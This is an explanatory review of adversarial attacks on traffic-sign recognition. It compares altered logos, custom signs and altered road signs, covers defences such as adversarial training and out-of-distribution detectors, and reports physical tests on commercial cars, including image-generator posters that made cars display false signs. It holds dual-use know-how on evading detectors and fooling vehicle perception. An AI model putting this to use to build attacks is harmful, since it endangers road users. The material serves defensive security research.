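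A second test could put people in a driving simulator and make the car brake for either an altered logo or a counterfeit stop sign. If drivers took over much sooner when the car braked for the logo, the counterfeit would work better against a car with a supervising driver.

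## Do defences stop attacks that start from other images?

The defences that researchers have tested make these attacks harder but do not stop them. In digital tests with printable signs, adversarial training cut the success rate of every attack by more than two thirds. After this training, altered logos and Custom Signs succeeded more often than altered road signs, though all the rates were low. Detectors that reject unfamiliar pictures catch most unaltered ones but miss many that an attacker has altered.

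### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss $\ell_f(x, y)$, which is high when the classifier $f$ gives the correct label $y$ of an image $x$ a low probability. Sitawarin and colleagues trained another copy of the Multi-scale CNN with the loss

$$\ell_f^{\text{adv}}(x, y) = \alpha\,\ell_f(x, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_f(\tilde{x}, y)$$

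where $\tilde{x}$ is an attacked copy of $x$. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the original and the attacked copy count equally.

They made the attacked copies with the fast gradient sign method:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell_f(x, y)\big)$$

For each colour value, the program calculates whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, then moves it by $\epsilon$ in that direction. It does this once, with $\epsilon$ at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ideally, the training would have used the sign attack itself, but that takes about 60 seconds per image. Attacking all 86,000 training images one at a time would take about 60 days, and the training went through them 15 times.

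Every attacked copy in this loss lies within a set distance of a training image and keeps that image's label, so training pushes the network to give the same answer for all images within that distance of each training sign. A logo can't appear in the loss because none of the 43 classes is its correct label. Training therefore doesn't directly control how the network responds to logos, and any protection against attacks that start from them is a side effect.

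Adversarial training on road signs could plausibly also help against attacks that start from logos. It makes the logits change less when images of road signs are perturbed, and the same weights process logos. How far this protection extends has to be tested.

### The defended sign classifier

These are the white-box success rates on the adversarially trained network. The last column shows how much of each attack's digital success (VAS) on the undefended network is left.

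| Attack | VAS | SPAS | Average confidence when successful | Share of undefended VAS left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution (auxiliary signs) | 2.53% | 2.47% | 0.94 | 5% |
| Logo | 11.42% | 7.42% | 0.81 | 13% |
| Custom Sign | 6.67% | 5.77% | 1.00 | 23% |

Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that the Logo attack is about three to four times as effective as the in-distribution attack. The ratios are 3.0 for SPAS and 4.5 for VAS. The average perturbation was slightly smaller for the logos (36.12) than for the road signs (38.92), so larger perturbations don't explain the difference. The Custom Sign attack did better than the in-distribution attack on the defended network, although it did worse on the undefended one.

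The defence also worked well against all three. The Logo attack failed in 124 of 140 attempts, up from 20 before. However, accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 98.50% to 96.37%, which more than doubles the error rate.

An attacker who can discard failures would still get some working images. If each attempt took a minute, finding one that works digitally would take about 9 minutes on average for a logo, 15 for a Custom Sign and 40 for a road sign. Finding one that also works in print would probably take longer.

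The comparison is based on only 16 successes for the logos, 12 for the Custom Signs and about 11 for the road signs. All 16 successful logos could be versions of the same one. If the attempts were independent, the Logo attack's lead of 9 percentage points in VAS would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. With a correlation of 0.1 between attacks on the same starting image, the margin grows to about 9 points, as large as the lead. The Logo attack also has lower confidence, so a strict threshold would reject some of its successes.

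The in-distribution attack looks much stronger on the small GTSRB test images. Against the same defended network, it reached a VAS of 36.35% and a SPAS of 27.52%, more than three times the Logo attack's rates. As on the undefended network, which attack ranks higher depends on which road sign pictures represent the in-distribution case. The small images need no mask or re-sizing, which helps the attacker, but the defence was also supposed to work best on this kind of image.

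The weak attack used in training probably explains much of this. It changed each image in one crude step, while the sign attack refines its pattern over as many as 3,000 steps, and a network can learn to resist the crude pattern but remain vulnerable to a refined one. The changes used in training were nevertheless much larger than the ones that fooled the network. Moving all 3,072 colour values by 0.3 gives a total change of up to 922, while the sign attack's total change averaged only 31.57 on these images.

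Adversarial training does not help against lenticular signs that show the driver and the camera different pictures, because the camera captures an ordinary road sign and the classifier labels it correctly.

### Stronger training on other images

Sehwag and colleagues tested a stronger version of the defence on CIFAR-10, with its ten classes of animal and vehicle photographs. Both the training and the test used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps. For an attack with target $T$, each step is

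$$\tilde{x}^{\,t} = \Pi\Big(\tilde{x}^{\,t-1} - a\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla \ell(\tilde{x}^{\,t-1}, T)\big)\Big)$$

Here $a$ is the step size. If a colour value is more than 8 away from its value in the starting image, on a scale of 0 to 255, $\Pi$ moves it back to that limit. In training, the steps raise the loss for the correct label instead of lowering the loss for a target label.

They ran the same tests on networks that read handwritten digits and on networks trained with a provable defence. This table gives the share of attacks that reached a randomly chosen target. VOC12 is another collection of photographs.

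| Starting images | Photograph network, iterative training | Photograph network, provable defence | Digit network, iterative training | Digit network, provable defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 22.9% | 15.1% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 23.4% | 97.2% | 72.1% |
| VOC12 | 54.9% | 26.4% | 99.3% | 68.7% |
| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 19.8% | 95.4% | 58.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 29.1% | 100% | 79.0% |
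| Handwritten digits | 5.1% | 3.9% | (in-distribution) | (in-distribution) |

On the photograph network with iterative training, attacks that started from random noise succeeded almost four times as often as attacks on in-distribution images. On the digit network, the defence stopped nearly all in-distribution attacks but almost no out-of-distribution attacks. These results suggest that adversarial training mainly protects a network on inputs close to its training images, and they are much stronger evidence for this than the 16 successful logos.

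The handwritten digits are an exception. They are out-of-distribution for the photograph network, yet attacks that started from them succeeded less often than in-distribution attacks. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the structure of the digit images is responsible. So a picture isn't a good starting point just because it belongs to no class. A logo has bold shapes and flat colours, which may make it more like a digit than a photograph, so results from photographs may not apply to it.

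Success also depends on the target class. Attacks starting from noise succeeded 87.9% of the time when the target was random, but 7.1% when it was the class the network considered least likely. With the least likely class as the target, attacks starting from in-distribution images succeeded 5.1% of the time. A random target is the least likely class about one time in nine, so the results for noise imply a success rate of about 98% for the other eight classes. An attacker who needs the network to see one particular sign, such as "stop", may therefore find this easy or nearly impossible, depending on the starting image.

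Even in-distribution attacks succeed more often when they can move further from the training images. When the researchers raised the permitted change from 8, the limit used in training, to 16, in-distribution success rose from 22.9% to 65.6%. Success rose from 44.9% to 83.8% for attacks that started from ImageNet pictures, and to 100% for those that started from noise.

Another defence, adversarial logit pairing, did not show the same pattern. It adds a penalty when a network gives an image and its attacked copy different logits. On ImageNet, 99.4% of in-distribution attacks still succeeded, compared with 48.5% of attacks from noise. The defence already failed on ordinary images, so starting from noise gave the attacker no advantage.

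### What a proof covers

Iterative adversarial training resists the attacks that researchers have tried, but it comes with no guarantee, and a better attack could do more damage. The provable defence can certify that no change to a given image, up to a set size, will alter its label. The program calculates a region that contains every output the network could produce for such changes, then checks the worst case in that region. A certificate is never wrong, because the region includes every possible output. But the region is larger than the true set of outputs, so the program may fail to certify an image that is safe.

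The provable defence's results on photographs, 15.1% and 29.1%, are consistent with its certificates, because Sehwag and colleagues attacked the network with changes of up to 8, outside the certified range. They had trained it for changes of only up to 2 because training for changes of 8 left a network that classified only 27.1% of ordinary test images correctly. The network they used still classified only 66.2% correctly. Its average confidence was 0.32 on successful attacks that started from noise and 0.57 on correctly classified ordinary images, so a confidence threshold might remove many of those attacks.

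On the digit network, the training and the attack used the same limit on the size of changes, but the attack's success rate still rose from 0.6% when it started from digits to 72.1% when it started from ImageNet pictures. The training had never made those pictures certifiable. The program could try to certify a logo too. A certificate would show that small changes can't alter the logo's label, which would stop an attacker from choosing the sign, but the classifier would still label the logo as a road sign.

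A certificate of this kind also covers only changes that keep every colour value within the limit. The Custom Sign attack can repaint a heart or a line of text in any colours, so even a valid certificate does not cover it.

### Detectors that reject unfamiliar pictures

Another defence is to reject a logo before the car acts on the label the classifier gives it. An out-of-distribution detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each picture and rejects those that score below a threshold $\tau$. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, so the sign system's confidence threshold is already a basic detector. Researchers usually set $\tau$ so that 95% of in-distribution pictures pass and the other 5% are wrongly rejected.

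A confidence threshold fails against a successful attack because the attack raises the probability of the target class, and the confidence is the highest class probability. If the target class reaches 0.99, the image passes any threshold below 0.99, even if the attacker didn't design the attack to evade it.

In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) explain why an attacker has an easier task when starting from a strange picture. Familiarity scores measure how strongly a picture shows features the network knows. The attacker has to raise only one logit to make a strange picture look familiar, but may have to lower many to make a familiar picture look strange.

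They tested this on a network trained on 20 classes of small photographs, which had to recognise pictures from 180 other classes as new. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen familiar picture gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen new one, so guessing would give 0.5. Without an attack it was 0.83. A one-step attack on the new pictures reduced it to 0.12, and a many-step attack to 0.01, so the altered new pictures almost always scored higher than the familiar ones. A detector could reject suspiciously high scores, but an attacker who knew about the upper limit could aim below it.

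ODIN, a well-known detector, adjusts the confidence before comparing it with the threshold. It slightly changes each picture to raise its confidence, which tends to help in-distribution pictures more, and it divides all the logits by a large number, usually 1,000, before applying softmax. With $N$ classes, the score is then approximately

$$S(x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{\phi_{\max}(x) - \bar{\phi}(x)}{1000}\right)$$

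where $\phi_{\max}$ is the highest logit and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average. This separates unaltered pictures better than plain confidence does, but an attack that lifts the target's logit well above the rest still raises the score.

Sehwag and colleagues found that ODIN caught more than 78% of unaltered pictures from each outside source. After an attack with a limit of 8, it missed between 68.8% and 81.6% of the pictures from the four image collections. It missed none of the altered noise on one network but nearly all of it on another.

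A confidence-calibrated classifier did better. It is trained to spread its probability evenly when shown artificial pictures from the edges of the known classes. It missed a little under half of the altered photographs and far fewer of the digits. Even with no limit on the size of the change, its miss rate didn't come close to 100%. The researchers suspect that the attacker's search gets little useful information from this network about which way to change the picture. If so, a different kind of search may fool it more often.

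Sitawarin and colleagues left open whether adversarial example detectors would catch out-of-distribution attacks. Sehwag and colleagues later tested two detectors, feature squeezing and MagNet. Feature squeezing stopped almost no attacks on the digit and photograph networks, whether the attacks started from in-distribution or out-of-distribution images. MagNet uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its training images and tends to reproduce others badly. On CIFAR-10, attacks that started from out-of-distribution photographs got past MagNet and reached their target more than 92% of the time, slightly more often than in-distribution attacks.

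With MagNet defending the digit network, attacks that started from out-of-distribution pictures succeeded 0% to 1.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for attacks that started from digits. The autoencoder's errors on the out-of-distribution pictures were about ten times the threshold, too large for a small perturbation to hide. A detector that checks what a picture looks like, instead of how confident the classifier is, can therefore make out-of-distribution attacks harder than in-distribution ones. The approach might suit road signs, which are also simple and fairly uniform, but a round logo resembles a road sign more than a photograph resembles a digit.

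### A class for everything else

Sehwag and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They gave the classifier an extra output, the background class, for pictures that belong to no other class, and trained it on attacked versions of such pictures. The loss is

$$\tilde{\ell}(x_{\text{in}}, x_{\text{out}}, y) = \alpha\,\tilde{\ell}(x_{\text{in}}, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{\ell}(x_{\text{out}}, y_b)$$

where $\tilde{\ell}$ is the adversarial training loss, $x_{\text{in}}$ is an ordinary training image with label $y$, $x_{\text{out}}$ is an outside picture, and $y_b$ is the background class. This fills the gap in ordinary adversarial training by giving outside pictures a correct label.

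Nguyen and colleagues trained their extra class only on deceptive images from earlier rounds. Here, the program creates new attacks throughout training, so the network has to keep resisting them.

The researchers added a background class of 5,000 out-of-distribution images, the same number as in each CIFAR-10 class. The table shows the share of attacks that avoided the background class and reached their target, with a perturbation limit of 8.

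| Outside pictures used in training | Attacks from ImageNet | From VOC12 | From internet photographs | From noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 54.9% | 46.3% | 88.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 42.9% | 51.2% | 45.4% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | 7.4% | 36.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| VOC12 | 15.8% | 32.2% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Internet photographs | 39.1% | 54.5% | 0.9% | 42.3% |
| All four, 5,000 from each | 8.6% | 31.6% | 1.3% | 0% |

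Training on ImageNet pictures cut the success of attacks that started from other ImageNet pictures by more than 80%, and it helped against every other source in the table. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1 percentage point when training used one outside source and 3.1 points when it used all four. Attacks on in-distribution images succeeded about as often as before.

Which attacks the defence stops depends heavily on the pictures used to train it. Training on digits gave almost no protection against attacks that start from photographs. Training on the internet photographs nearly eliminated attacks that start from the same collection but barely affected those that start from VOC12 images. The network may have learned a trait of that collection, such as the effect of shrinking large photographs, instead of learning in general what lies outside the ten classes. A background class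 trained on logos downloaded from the web could likewise fail to generalise to what a camera sees on the street.

The size of the change matters here too. With a limit of 16, attacks still succeeded when they started from 49.0% of ImageNet pictures and 80.2% of VOC12 pictures, even after training on all four sources. Sehwag, Sitawarin and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the robustness of open-world machine learning*, the published version of the study, call the remedy "a preliminary design", which seems right. For road signs, the training would need to include logos, advertisements, blank discs and graffiti, and an attacker would look for whatever it left out.

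### The cost for ordinary pictures

Adversarial training can make a detector worse at its normal job. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, tested six detectors on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knows the whole system. The attack minimises

$$\lambda\,D_h(x) + \ell(f(x), T)$$

where $D_h(x)$ is how unusual the detector $h$ finds the picture, and $\lambda$ sets how much the search concentrates on the detector. With ordinarily trained classifiers, attacks from photographs passed the detector and reached the target more than 80% of the time for all six detectors, and 100% of the time for ODIN.

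With an adversarially trained classifier, those rates fell to between 20% and 53%. But the four detectors that rely on the classifier's output or internal features became much worse at recognising unaltered outside pictures. The table gives the share that each detector missed.

| Detector | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, adversarial training | VOC12, ordinary training | VOC12, adversarial training |
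|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7% | 72.8% | 17.8% | 65.3% |
| Network Agnostophobia | 22.2% | 58.6% | 25.3% | 61.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3% | 46.0% | 10.8% | 63.5% |
| Outlier Exposure | 31.1% | 68.6% | 23.4% | 68.7% |

Song and colleagues trace this to the network's internal features. In an ordinarily trained network, the features of CIFAR-10 images form groups clearly separate from those of other pictures. After adversarial training, the groups overlap considerably. It makes the network ignore fine details that an attacker could exploit, and some of those details apparently help identify unfamiliar pictures.

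This could be a bad trade-off for a car, which passes many more unaltered logos than altered ones. If ODIN behaved the same way on the street, altered logos would be less dangerous, but it would accept about 730 of every 1,000 unaltered logos as signs instead of 250.

The two detectors that don't use the classifier's features avoid this loss, but they were poor to begin with. The autoencoder detector missed 53.5% of unaltered ImageNet pictures and 93.6% of the internet photographs.

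### Newer detectors and road signs

Researchers have since built detectors designed to withstand attack. *HALO* (2025) extends TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on ordinary images against stable predictions on attacked ones. HALO adds a term to the loss to improve both classification and detection. The paper reports that the method outperforms earlier detectors on several datasets and resists transfer attacks.

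Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, still describe leading detectors as highly susceptible to attack. Their own detector, ROSS, works with a classifier that is already trained. It adds random noise to make several copies of a picture, scores each copy, and takes the median score $S_{\text{med}}$ and the typical deviation from it, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$. The idea is that scores for familiar pictures stay steady under noise, while scores for unfamiliar ones jump around. The final score is

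$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

where $S_{95}$ is a level that 95% of familiar pictures exceed, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for steadiness. Take $S_{95} = 0.8$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and a picture with a median of 0.9. If its scores deviate by 0.02, the final score is 1.4. If they deviate by 0.2, it is only 0.95. A picture with a median below 0.8 gets no bonus, however steady its scores are.

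Stoica and colleagues report that ROSS improves on earlier methods by up to 40 points on a 100-point version of the ranking measure described above. They tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it resisted attacks in these experiments, but its resistance is not guaranteed. They argue that ROSS resists attacks that follow gradients because it uses no gradients itself. This argument calls for some caution because feature squeezing also obstructs gradients, and Sehwag and colleagues got around it by substituting a smoother approximation.

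Altered logos may also be an unusually hard case for ROSS. The sign attack optimises a logo to keep the target label when the program tilts, dims and resizes it. If the logo is also stable under random noise, ROSS would give it the bonus meant for familiar pictures. Testing ROSS on the 140 altered logos from *DARTS* could show whether this happens, and would need no new attack.

Certified detectors aim to guarantee robustness. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites one that Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein proposed in 2020, and a later method described as provably robust "(almost) for free". A useful certificate for a logo would limit how confident the system could become after any small change to it. If that limit were below the system's threshold, no such change could make the system accept the logo as a sign.

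A detector can also meet its certified guarantees while missing almost all unfamiliar data. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies a detector that keeps learning from the unfamiliar data it collects. Its certificates limit false alarms and keep familiar data out of the collection. In a test where an attacker made unfamiliar data look more and more familiar, both guarantees held in every run, but the share of unfamiliar data that the detector caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. A car with such a detector would rarely reject a genuine sign, but it would accept almost anything the attacker had prepared.

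Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, tested three detectors, ODIN, Outlier Exposure and ATOM, on the German road signs used in *DARTS*. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier on outside pictures as well as signs. ATOM combines adversarial training with carefully selected outside pictures and an extra output for them, much like the background class. ATOM missed fewer than one in 1,000 unaltered outside pictures, while ODIN missed about one in ten.

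The attack searched an image generator's human and cartoon faces for one that would pass the detector and receive the chosen sign label. Against ATOM, it succeeded in more than half of its attempts with full access to the network, but in fewer than 3% when the attacker could see only the network's outputs. ODIN did worse than ATOM in both cases, and Outlier Exposure gave mixed results. The full-access rates may be too low, because changing the search routine raised success against ATOM on CIFAR-10 from 86% to 99%.

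ATOM's training covers images with small perturbations, but the generator creates these faces from scratch, so no such limit applies to them. In this respect they are closer to Custom Signs than to altered logos. Hu and Pang worked only with 32 × 32 pixel digital images, so their results don't show how often a printed face would get past the defence, or whether a logo would do so more often.

ATOM also lowered the share of genuine signs that the two networks accepted and classified correctly, from about 96% without any defence to 91–92%. Most of that drop comes from the threshold, which is set to reject about one genuine sign in twenty.

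## Would these attacks fool the sign recognition in today's cars?

Some false signs fool recent cars. In a 2025 test, two commercial cars drove past printed posters that most people don't take for road signs, and reported signs on nearly every pass. Attempts to hide real signs from cars have mostly failed. None of these tests used the Logo or Custom Sign attack, so any estimate of how well those would work depends on how current systems differ from the one in *DARTS*.

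### What has changed since 2018

The 2018 system sent every circle it found to the classifier. Current systems increasingly use neural networks both to find signs and to classify them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, distinguish fast one-stage detectors, such as YOLO, from more accurate two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN. Both kinds learn from street pictures with the signs marked, and treat everything else as background.

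Such a detector should report no sign when it sees a logo. It learns this much as Sehwag and colleagues' classifier does from its added background class, except that the detector's examples of non-signs are whatever else happened to be in its training scenes. This training should hinder attacks that start from a logo more than those that start from a road sign, because the perturbation has to make the detector report a sign at all, rather than only change which sign it reports. This is an inference, and a detector that saw few round logos in training may not have learned to ignore them.

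In tests of one commercial device, a sign's shape mattered but its colours did not. For *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) projected speed limit signs onto a screen while a car with a Mobileye 630 PRO drove towards it. The device read the signs in every colour scheme they tried, including black and white, but ignored them in all seven shapes that weren't round, including a triangle, a hexagon and a star. A round logo in its own colours could therefore fool the device, but a rectangular advertisement would need to contain something round.

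The researchers also projected 21 speed limits that real signs don't use. The device ignored 15 of them, although Nassi and colleagues conclude that the system does not ignore incorrect signs. It read "5" correctly and showed a wrong limit for the other five. It displayed 69 as 60, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. A "69" sign is out-of-distribution by the label-based definition because it belongs to none of the device's classes, and the device misread it without any perturbation.

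Whether an attack works also depends on its target class. Only two of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested recognise stop signs. In the other two, a logo or road sign altered to be classified as a stop sign would have no effect.

Many systems also track a sign across video frames, and may require several frames to agree. This should hinder the Logo attack more than an altered road sign, because the classifier gave the printed logos the target label less consistently in the 2018 drive-by test. This is also an inference, based on two signs per attack.

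A car that checks signs against a map of speed limits could reject a false sign, whatever picture the attacker started from, so the check should hinder both attacks about equally. But a car can't reject every sign missing from its map, because roadworks bring temporary ones. It is also unclear how many cars make this check. Wang and colleagues found camera-based sign recognition at 13 or more of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. For 12 of these, the websites and manuals mention only the camera. This is weak evidence that the cars don't use a map, since a manual may leave out such details. However, all four test cars read unaltered signs on a rooftop, where no map could have listed them.

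Other sensors probably don't change the comparison. Lidar, which measures distances with a laser, could reveal that a projected sign has no solid object behind it, but it couldn't distinguish a printed logo from a printed road sign this way, because both are solid.

### Hiding a real sign from four cars

Wang and colleagues ran the largest test so far of published attacks on commercial cars, using four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. By their count, only two earlier studies had tested printed attacks on a commercial car, and each used a single model. Wang and colleagues name five models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but do not disclose which four they tested.

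The researchers tried only hiding attacks, which aim to stop the system from reporting a real sign. They put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs, using three published methods, including a version of Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack. The cars' software is closed, so they used transfer attacks, computed on two detectors they could access. Each car drove towards the sign at 5 mph on a sunny afternoon, three times for every combination.

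One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limits, and one recognises both, which gives 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The attack never worked in 28 of these and worked all three times in the other two. This success rate of 6.67% is far below the 51.6% that the original papers report on average for transfer between detectors. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

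Each combination was tested in only three runs, and an attack that fails three times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 63%. However, every combination gave the same result in all three runs, so success seems to depend much more on the car and the sticker than on the particular drive. Both successes were against the same car's stop sign recognition, so it may be more useful to say that one of five car and sign pairs was vulnerable than that attacks work 6.67% of the time.

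Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be easy to hide a sign from some commercial systems because their makers have tried to reduce false alarms. If so, passing off a logo as a sign should be harder. This is speculation about closed software, but it is a good reason not to assume that a car that misses altered signs will also detect false ones.

All the stickers were on real signs, so the starting images were in-distribution, and the attacks had no target class. The result therefore can't show how often an attack that starts from a logo would work.

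### How a car remembers a sign

The low success rate may be partly due to what Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization, in which a car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position. Ordinary tracking keeps a sign for about three seconds at most. The researchers parked each of four cars, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. The fourth, which was tested with a stop sign, never did.

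Remembering detected signs makes hiding attacks harder, because the car needs to detect the real sign only once during its approach. It also makes it easier to create a false sign, known as an appearing attack, because one false detection is enough. The Logo and Custom Sign attacks are appearing attacks when the altered poster stands where no road sign belongs.

The researchers propose two measures that take this into account. Suppose the system can read an unaltered sign from a distance $d$, the car travels at speed $v$, and the system needs a time $t$ to memorise a sign. It then has about $m = d/(vt)$ chances to do so. Divide the distance into $n$ equal stretches and let $f_i$ be the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which the attack succeeds. The chance of hiding a sign for the whole approach is

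$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n}$$

and the chance of making a false sign appear at least once is

$$\text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,m/n}$$

In each formula, $f_i$ refers to the attack in question. If $f_i$ has the same value $f$ in every stretch, the formulas reduce to $f^m$ and $1-(1-f)^m$. The table shows the results for five values of $f$.

| Success per frame | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
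|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 99.97% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.99% |

An attack that hides a sign in 80% of frames therefore fails on two out of three drives, while an attack that creates a false sign in only 20% of frames succeeds on two out of three.

Wang and colleagues applied the measures to printed attacks filmed outdoors and tested on research detectors. With full access to the detector, the sticker attack hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and its SysHA is 6.6%. They also compared the hiding and appearing forms of SIB, an attack published in 2019. The appearing form succeeded in about a third as many frames as the hiding form, but over the whole approach its success rate was higher, at 87.6% against 45.1%. On six other detectors, the rates were 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding.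 They did not try appearing attacks on the four cars, so the appearing rates are calculated.

These numbers depend heavily on $t$. The memory tests show only that one second is enough, so Wang and colleagues averaged over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. For the sticker attack at 30 mph, the formula gives a SysHA of 15% if the car needs a full second and 0.05% if it needs a quarter of a second.

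The formulas also treat the chances of success in each frame as independent, which is doubtful because every combination in the car tests either always worked or never did. If a kind of false sign succeeds in 20% of frames because one design in five always works and the rest never do, memory doesn't help the attacker. The success rate over the whole approach is then still 20%, not the 67% the formulas give. The true effect of memory is probably between these two cases.

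### What memory would do for a logo

With five independent chances, the Logo attack's success rate in the 2018 drive-by test would rise from 52.50% to about 98%, and that of the altered road signs from 92.82% to nearly 100%. The logo's transfer rate would rise from 32.73% to 86%. A car with this kind of memory could remove most of the Logo attack's disadvantage on the road. But the calculation assumes that a modern detector is fooled as often as the 2018 system, which probably overstates the attacker's chances.

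Memory may help a logo more than an altered road sign for another reason. When the attack fails in some frames, the system may read the altered road sign as the original one, which conflicts with the reading the attack produces. Wang and colleagues explain that the outcome then depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. The attack has to work from far away if the car keeps its first reading, while an attack on a speed limit has to work close to the sign if the car updates its reading. A logo produces no conflicting reading if the detector ignores it whenever the attack fails. This is an inference from the design, since nobody has compared the two on a car with memory.

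The makers of such a system have good reason to require strong evidence before it memorises a sign, since a mistake lasts until the car has passed the sign. A strict requirement would give an attack fewer chances and make each one less likely to succeed.

### Altered speed limits on a production car

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) ran the closest commercial test to the in-distribution attack in *DARTS*. They extended the same method, starting from real speed limit signs and targeting other speed limits. They simulated different lighting by scaling the brightness of the whole picture instead of adding a constant, and kept their changes to the signs grey so that the signs might look worn instead of tampered with.

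About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap, at speeds between 30 and 70 km/h. The researchers had no access to the car's classifier. They counted a drive as a success if the car reported the chosen speed limit or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute, which they hadn't expected, and as a failure if the car didn't react to the sign. Because the 40% includes freezes, the share of signs that produced the chosen speed limit must be lower.

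Morgulis and colleagues showed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television, photographed them from various angles, and kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of the usable views. They then chose by hand which of these to print. The 40% is therefore the success rate of the best candidates, as in the 2018 drive-by test. It shouldn't be compared directly with the 6.67% from the four-car study, which is for an attack that hides the speed limit instead of replacing it with another.

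### Posters made by an image generator

The strongest recent evidence for false signs comes from Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their attack, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model, which turns a written description into a picture, to search for an image that a detector classifies as the target sign but people see as something else, such as a ghost or a panda. The search can start from random noise, a reference picture that the attacker supplies, or a real road sign.

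The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 cm square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The detector reported the target sign in 83.3% of all frames. For a false stop sign, the rate was 85.4% in sunshine and 47.8% at night. For a false 5 km/h limit, it was at least 96.6% in every kind of light. By the formula above, even the 47.8% rate would give a 96% probability of at least one false detection in five independent chances.

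They then drove two commercial cars past the posters, ten times for each arrangement. The cars displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a warning of children crossing, in 97% of runs. Between runs, they moved the car away and made sure the last sign had been cleared from its memory. In a separate simulation with a false stop sign, the car stopped in all ten trials, while posters from three earlier attacks never made it stop.

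Of 121 participants, 21% thought that a DiffSign picture showed a real sign of the target type, compared with 90% for ordinary signs. But only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so a poster can apparently look odd without looking like a sign. The study did not test whether drivers would notice such a poster as they passed.

Ma and colleagues also compared different starting images, but only in digital tests. They pasted each picture onto street scenes at various sizes and angles. The table shows the share of these scenes in which a detector reported the target.

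| Starting image | Target: stop sign | Target: Chinese speed limit sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.2% | 14.6% |
| Reference picture | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Real road sign | 85.8% | 82.5% |

Starting from a real sign worked best for both targets. Random noise did so badly for the speed limit target because the image generator had learned little about Chinese speed limit signs. The posters that fooled the cars with a false speed limit therefore probably did not start from noise.

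This is the nearest thing to a comparison of logos and road signs on a modern detector, but the attack's task can differ from the one in *DARTS*. In *DARTS*, the in-distribution attack starts from one sign and aims for another. DiffSign can start from a real 5 km/h sign, aim for "5 km/h", and change the parts that people read. The picture then starts in the target class, and the attack only has to keep it there. The reference pictures also impose a style on the result, which may lower the success rate. The figures therefore don't show that an altered road sign would succeed more often than an altered logo if both had to reach the same new class.

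The researchers also removed features of a stop sign one at a time from the written description. When they removed the lettering, the detector still reported a stop sign in 82% of pictures, but only 19% of people recognised one. The detector reported a stop sign in 62% of pictures without the usual shape and 69% without the usual colour. A red logo with eight sides might therefore be a better starting image for a false stop sign than the round logos in *DARTS*, while a round logo with a red rim might suit a false speed limit. This is a guess based on one detector, and systems differ. Colour made no difference to the Mobileye device, for example.

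### Patches around the edge of a real sign

TSEP-Attack, from *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), starts from real road signs and adds a thin ring that follows each sign's outline, leaving the number or symbol uncovered. The ring covers less than 10% of the picture on average, and its colours and texture match the surroundings. The attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success.

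In digital tests, the ring fooled four classifiers between 80% and 92% of the time at its best. The physical test used altered signs printed on A4 paper and photographed with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. The classifier used to design the ring misread 78.3% of the photographs, and the other three misread between 43.3% and 51.7%. All four classifiers read the unaltered prints correctly.

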